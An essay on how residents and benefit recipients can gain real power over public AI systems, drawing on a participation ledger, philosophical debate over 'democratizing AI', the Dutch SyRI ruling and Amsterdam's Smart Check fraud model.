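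Suppose wheelchair users tell a city that its image generator, which shows residents how a new square might look, keeps drawing steps at every entrance. The ledger would handle the complaint like this:

1. An entry records who took part, how the organizers recruited them, what they consented to, and what they were paid.
2. The city retrains the model, and the ledger links that change to the complaint.
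3. A test shows whether the change worked. The model might draw a step-free entrance in 12 of 50 images before retraining and 38 afterward.
4. The city reruns the test on every new version. If the count falls to 15, everyone can see that an update has undone the improvement.
5. Community representatives who hold a "capability voucher" can ask the city to restrict the feature or pause it until the model passes again.
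6. The people who contributed the test receive "participation credits", which can lead to payment if the test keeps catching problems.

The vouchers work only inside an organization that has agreed to honor them, which Mushkani calls an adoption boundary. A city could write them into its contract with a vendor, but that wouldn't bind the company that built the underlying model.

Mushkani derived the ledger's design from documents about four urban AI projects, including the Montréal work on images of public spaces. The projects mostly described participation in prose, and contributions were hard to trace from one version of a system to the next. So far Mushkani has checked only that the data format works. No city has used the ledger, and there is no evidence yet that it gives anyone more influence.

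The ledger would still be a clearly better record than an acceptance rate. The repeated tests are its best part because they would let people check the next year whether a promise had been kept. But a before-and-after test can't rule out that the city's engineers were already planning to fix the entrances, so the ledger should also include their dated plans from before the complaint.

The more serious worry is that the ledger would record only what is easy to record. Pandey and Saxena argue that audit logs and similar tools can make filtering worse, because a more refined system is better at screening out whatever doesn't fit its categories. If residents persuaded the city not to buy the generator, the strongest influence they could have would leave almost no trace, because there would be no new version to test and no change to link. Meanwhile, 400 minor edits would fill the ledger and look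 like successful participation. Credits could add to the bias by rewarding complaints that are easy to turn into tests. Mushkani recognizes that payment can lead to gaming and inequity and says it needs careful rules.

The format already has room for workshop discussions, reports of harm and changes to policy, so it could also require an entry for demands the city refused, with the reasons. A separate entry could cover systems the city dropped before building them. These additions would answer part of the criticism, though someone would still have to decide how to word each demand.

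The voucher is the only part of the ledger that would let participants stop anything, and the organization decides whether to issue it. A city that adopted the rest of the ledger without the vouchers would keep good records of participants' advice but could still ignore it.

### Checking a planned process

Anyone invited to take part can ask for evidence of these features before agreeing. An honest consultation may have very few of them. If there is time for only one question, the most useful one is what happens if participants say no. The documents below would settle most of the other questions.

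| Feature | Document that would prove it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Participation before the main choice | A dated options paper that includes "do not deploy", and a procurement timetable | The agency has already chosen a vendor, or asks only how to use the system |
| Legal precondition | The law or ordinance that makes a decision invalid without participation | The agency cites its "commitment to engagement" |
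| Power to delay or refuse | Terms of reference that say who can pause the decision, for how long, and who can overrule them | Participants "inform" or "shape" a decision that nobody describes |
| Right to information | A list of records that participants can demand, with a deadline and someone to appeal to | The agency or vendor decides what is relevant |
| Paid time, staff and advice | A budget with payments for participants and an expert they choose themselves | The vendor's staff explain the system, and nobody else does |
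| Reasoned reply | A published duty to answer each recommendation, with a date and a consequence for missing it | A promise to "consider" the report, or an acceptance rate with no earlier draft |
| Monitoring | A schedule of later checks, and the name of someone who must act on failures | The panel disbands on the day it reports |
| Organized constituency | Signed support from a membership group that chose its own representatives and can leave | The agency picked every participant, and none of them has to report back to anyone |

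## When is it a mistake to give participants more power?

A group can have most of the features in this checklist and use them against people who aren't taking part. Homeowners around Boston get early notice of housing projects and hire lawyers to delay or block them, which leaves less housing for people looking for a home. Giving participants more power increases the effect of a process, whoever takes part. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the participants are, what taking part demands of them, and whether somebody else could decide better.

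### Himmelreich's case

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposed the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so somebody has to justify it.
2. People can demand a democratic say when an institution coerces them, has pervasive effects on their lives or binds them into a shared scheme such as taxation. AI does none of these things by itself. A fraud model has power over people only because a welfare agency uses it.
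3. Democracies already have legislatures and regulators to control such agencies. These can set broad rules, such as how well a system must perform, and leave details like the training data to experts. A new layer of participation would mostly duplicate their work.
4. Marginalized people have the least time, money and freedom to organize. Others will therefore dominate the process, which can make injustice worse.
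5. Participants have moral blind spots, so a popular process creates moral problems of its own.
6. A fair vote doesn't guarantee a fair result. A majority can approve an algorithm that discriminates against a minority.

Himmelreich opposes leaving AI to companies and officials, and wants the ordinary work of government departments and agencies to become more democratic. The welfare agency, for example, might have to defend its software before elected representatives instead of holding six evening meetings.

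Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) support participation, but they write in *Power to the People?* that laws and democratic institutions are a better place to settle some values. Protection from racial discrimination is an obvious candidate, because it shouldn't depend on who came to a meeting.

### What the replies establish

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reject the claim that AI doesn't coerce. They argue that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. This is a very broad use of "coerce", since nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either. The dispute hardly matters for public algorithms, because Himmelreich accepts that some public bodies are coercive. By his own test, a welfare agency's use of a fraud model needs democratic approval, though it remains an open question whether existing institutions provide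 it.

Legislatures often don't authorize particular uses of AI, according to Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. A parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text hasn't thereby authorized companies to replace their translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman also point out that civil servants in Dutch cities often develop AI systems on their own authority.

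The Pulitzer Center's investigation of Smart Check, Amsterdam's fraud model, found that elected councillors heard about the model only in March 2023, when staff had been working on it for years and the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, saw that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Benefit recipients on the Participation Council had seen the plan more than a year before the councillors did. So participation wasn't redundant in Amsterdam. But a rule requiring the elected council to approve such models in advance would have filled the same gap in oversight, and Himmelreich could support one.

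Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, replies to the point about unfair majorities. Lin argues that Himmelreich treats democracy mainly as elections and the counting of preferences. In a citizens' assembly, members also have to listen to each other's reasons, which gives a minority a better chance, although the majority can still ignore it. Lin adds that industry and the rich can capture elected institutions too. This weakens Himmelreich's alternative but doesn't show that participation would do better.

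Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is expensive and that more isn't always better, but think it is worth the expense when participants gain real control. If developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions to use, participants are like people under a kind dictator, who may treat them well today and stop tomorrow. The EU's AI Act leaves them in that position where it says that organizations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders". Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to put an independent person or body inside the design process to advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the input. Participants could contest the result, and rejecting the system altogether would have to be an option.

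Participation is hardest to justify when participants have no power, because they give up their evenings and get nothing in return. Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation is therefore strongest against the kind of consultation that agencies and companies mostly offer, which makes it a reason to give participants more power. But nobody has tested the proposed law, and the independent body would also need oversight.

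In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common objections to democratizing AI are mistaken, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks.

### When taking part costs too much

Wielinga and Buijsman call it "epistemic exploitation" when an organization keeps drawing on a disadvantaged group's knowledge mainly for its own benefit. Following the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, they compare this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. For example, a benefit recipient who explains why an agency's forms confuse people may save the agency a lot of money but still have to pay their own bus fare.

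Paying participants solves much of this, and it costs little compared with the systems under discussion. Suppose a panel of 12 people meets ten times, and each meeting takes three hours plus two hours of reading. That comes to 600 hours, or €12,000 at €20 an hour. Amsterdam paid Deloitte almost three times as much to review Smart Check. The city would also have to make sure the payments didn't reduce anyone's benefits.

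Mushkani suggests scaling the effort put into participation to the risk, and comparing the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system. By that standard, a chatbot that gives library opening hours doesn't need a panel, but a model that can trigger a home visit from a fraud investigator probably does.

Paying participants doesn't help people who are too ill to attend, and others may feel unable to refuse an invitation from the agency that controls their income. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that officials learn about these people's needs in other ways, such as informal conversations. They also recommend asking participants to govern a system rather than help design it, since governing takes less work and serves participants' own interests more directly.

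The objection to participation holds when nothing participants say can change the decision. Paying them would make the process less exploitative, but it would still be pointless. The village programs in Casey's review paid for years of facilitation but barely changed who made decisions.

### When the wrong people turn up

Choosing participants by lot is the usual remedy when the same confident people dominate meetings. It works well for questions that affect everyone about equally, but poorly for a welfare algorithm. Amsterdam has about 35,000 welfare recipients among some 930,000 residents, so a random panel of 25 residents would include about one recipient on average, and roughly one panel in three would have none.

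The city could instead choose panel members by lottery from the people the model would score. It has their addresses, and it could reserve places for applicants it had wrongly investigated. These members would know the system from experience, but they wouldn't have to answer to anyone. Delegates from a welfare union would have to answer to their union, although they might be less like other recipients. Lin also asks who would choose the panel's questions and whether the government would follow its answers. A lottery wouldn't resolve either issue.

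Until a group is reasonably representative, giving it a hearing is safer than giving it a veto, because officials can discount unrepresentative advice but not a binding vote. Some decisions also affect people whom no lottery can reach. Nobody has a list of everyone a general-purpose model will affect, and many of them live in other countries or haven't been born. Legal rights and regulators protect such people better than a panel could, though not perfectly.

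### Secrecy, speed and expertise

Some facts are dangerous to share. If a company finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, it shouldn't explain how at a public meeting. Speed can matter too, for example if a city discovers at midnight that its chatbot is leaking medical records. Officials or engineers have good reason to act alone in such moments, but the public can still debate the rules for them beforehand and take part in a review afterward. A few participants with security clearance could see the information that can't be shared with the rest.

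Agencies can also use urgency as an excuse for not giving participants more power. Amsterdam spent about three years developing Smart Check before the pilot, so it had plenty of time to ask whether to build it.

On expertise, Mushkani proposes that residents control the goals, limits and acceptable risks, while experts choose the methods. This is sensible, but many choices that look technical are partly about goals. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 benefit applications are fraudulent, and the agency has to choose how readily its model should flag them:

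| Setting | Fraudulent applications found | Honest applicants investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 100 applications | 15 | 85 |
| Flag 300 applications | 27 | 273 |

The looser setting finds 12 more frauds but also leads to investigations of 188 more honest people, about 16 for each extra fraud. An engineer can calculate that ratio but has no special knowledge of whether it is acceptable. People who have been investigated know more about the harm it does, and taxpayers have a stake too. Participants could set a maximum number of needless investigations per fraud found and let the engineers decide how to meet it.

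The objection that participants lack expertise is stronger when nobody can yet explain to them the effects of what they would be judging. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, notes that people often can't assess an AI system's impact at the design stage because it shows up only after long use. Gautam proposes setting up ways to hold developers accountable before they deploy anything.

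### Challenging a decision from outside

Everything so far assumes that people need a part in making the decision. They may do better with the means to attack it afterward. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the threat of a challenge keeps powerful organizations responsive, and protects people whom a consultation left out. They list three conditions for it to work:

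- People can organize, so that they can share the cost and notice that they have the same problem.
- Those who judge a challenge are separate from those who made the decision.
- People can get information that the organization doesn't control.

The Dutch case against SyRI shows how much a legal challenge can achieve. From 2014, the national government used this secret system to combine citizens' data and look for possible welfare fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the government introduced it despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's own legal adviser. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation then sued. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, and the government had to stop using the system.

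But the system had been legal for about six years by then. The judges also ruled only on that law, so Amsterdam could keep designing Smart Check. An individual victory can change even less. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbor who worked there secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won in court, yet Dutch policy continued to give fraud investigators wide powers over people's private lives.

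Courts can do more than a seat on an advisory panel when an agency has broken the law and somebody can prove it, but they offer little against a harmful but legal policy. They are also better at stopping a bad system than at choosing a good one. Unions and regulators can sometimes fill those gaps, but benefit recipients rarely have a union as strong as the Hollywood writers' guild. Cohen and Suzor want contestation to strengthen participation, not replace it.

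### Refusing to take part

Birhane and colleagues count abstention, silent protest and collective refusal as forms of participation, and point to the campaign by Māori to control their own data. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from its community. It turned down companies that wanted the recordings and instead built its own speech recognition tools.

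Te Hiku could refuse effectively because it had something the companies needed. Canada's boycotters could withhold only their endorsement, and the government went ahead without it. The Participation Council lost little by walking away from Smart Check, because it had already put its objections in writing and the city acted on some of them. Groups with no leverage probably do best to put their objections in writing before they leave. If they leave first, officials can truthfully say that nobody raised the problem.

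### One fraud model, decided two ways

If Amsterdam had let the Participation Council decide, Smart Check would have ended in March 2022 and no applicants would have gone through the pilot. The people most at risk would have made the final decision, and it would have been the right one, since the model later proved biased.

With a veto, the Participation Council would also have decided before the evidence came in, since the first bias test came two months after its advice. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, and a good model might have done it. The project also exposed the caseworkers' own bias, which the city might never have measured if it had stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. Testing the model's accuracy could not have resolved some of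 its objections, such as privacy. But giving a veto to a group that will always say no amounts to banning such models, and elected politicians should have to decide on a ban openly.

If the elected council decides and applicants can appeal, the decision is made by councillors who answer to taxpayers as well as recipients. They can also fund an alternative, such as more staff to meet people in person. Councillors can handle the technical questions too. According to openresearch.amsterdam, two parties asked for an extra session on how the model worked before the final vote in 2024.

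But benefit recipients are only about 4% of residents, and councillors may misjudge what they want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers rewarded them for accuracy. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

An appeal also comes too late to prevent the investigation, and it covers one person at a time. A woman wrongly flagged by the model couldn't have known that it made this mistake more often with women than with men. The Dutch government's algorithm register said that an employee would check the model's results, but to challenge the disparity she would have needed error rates for each group, and probably an organization to sue on behalf of everyone affected.

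The elected council should have the final decision, because it affects public money and every future applicant. But recipients need more than advice and an appeal. They could have the power to set a limit on needless investigations, which the council could change only by a public vote with stated reasons. They could also be able to suspend a project for six months and force the council to debate it. If the Participation Council had been able to do that in March 2022, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have learned about Smart Check a year earlier.
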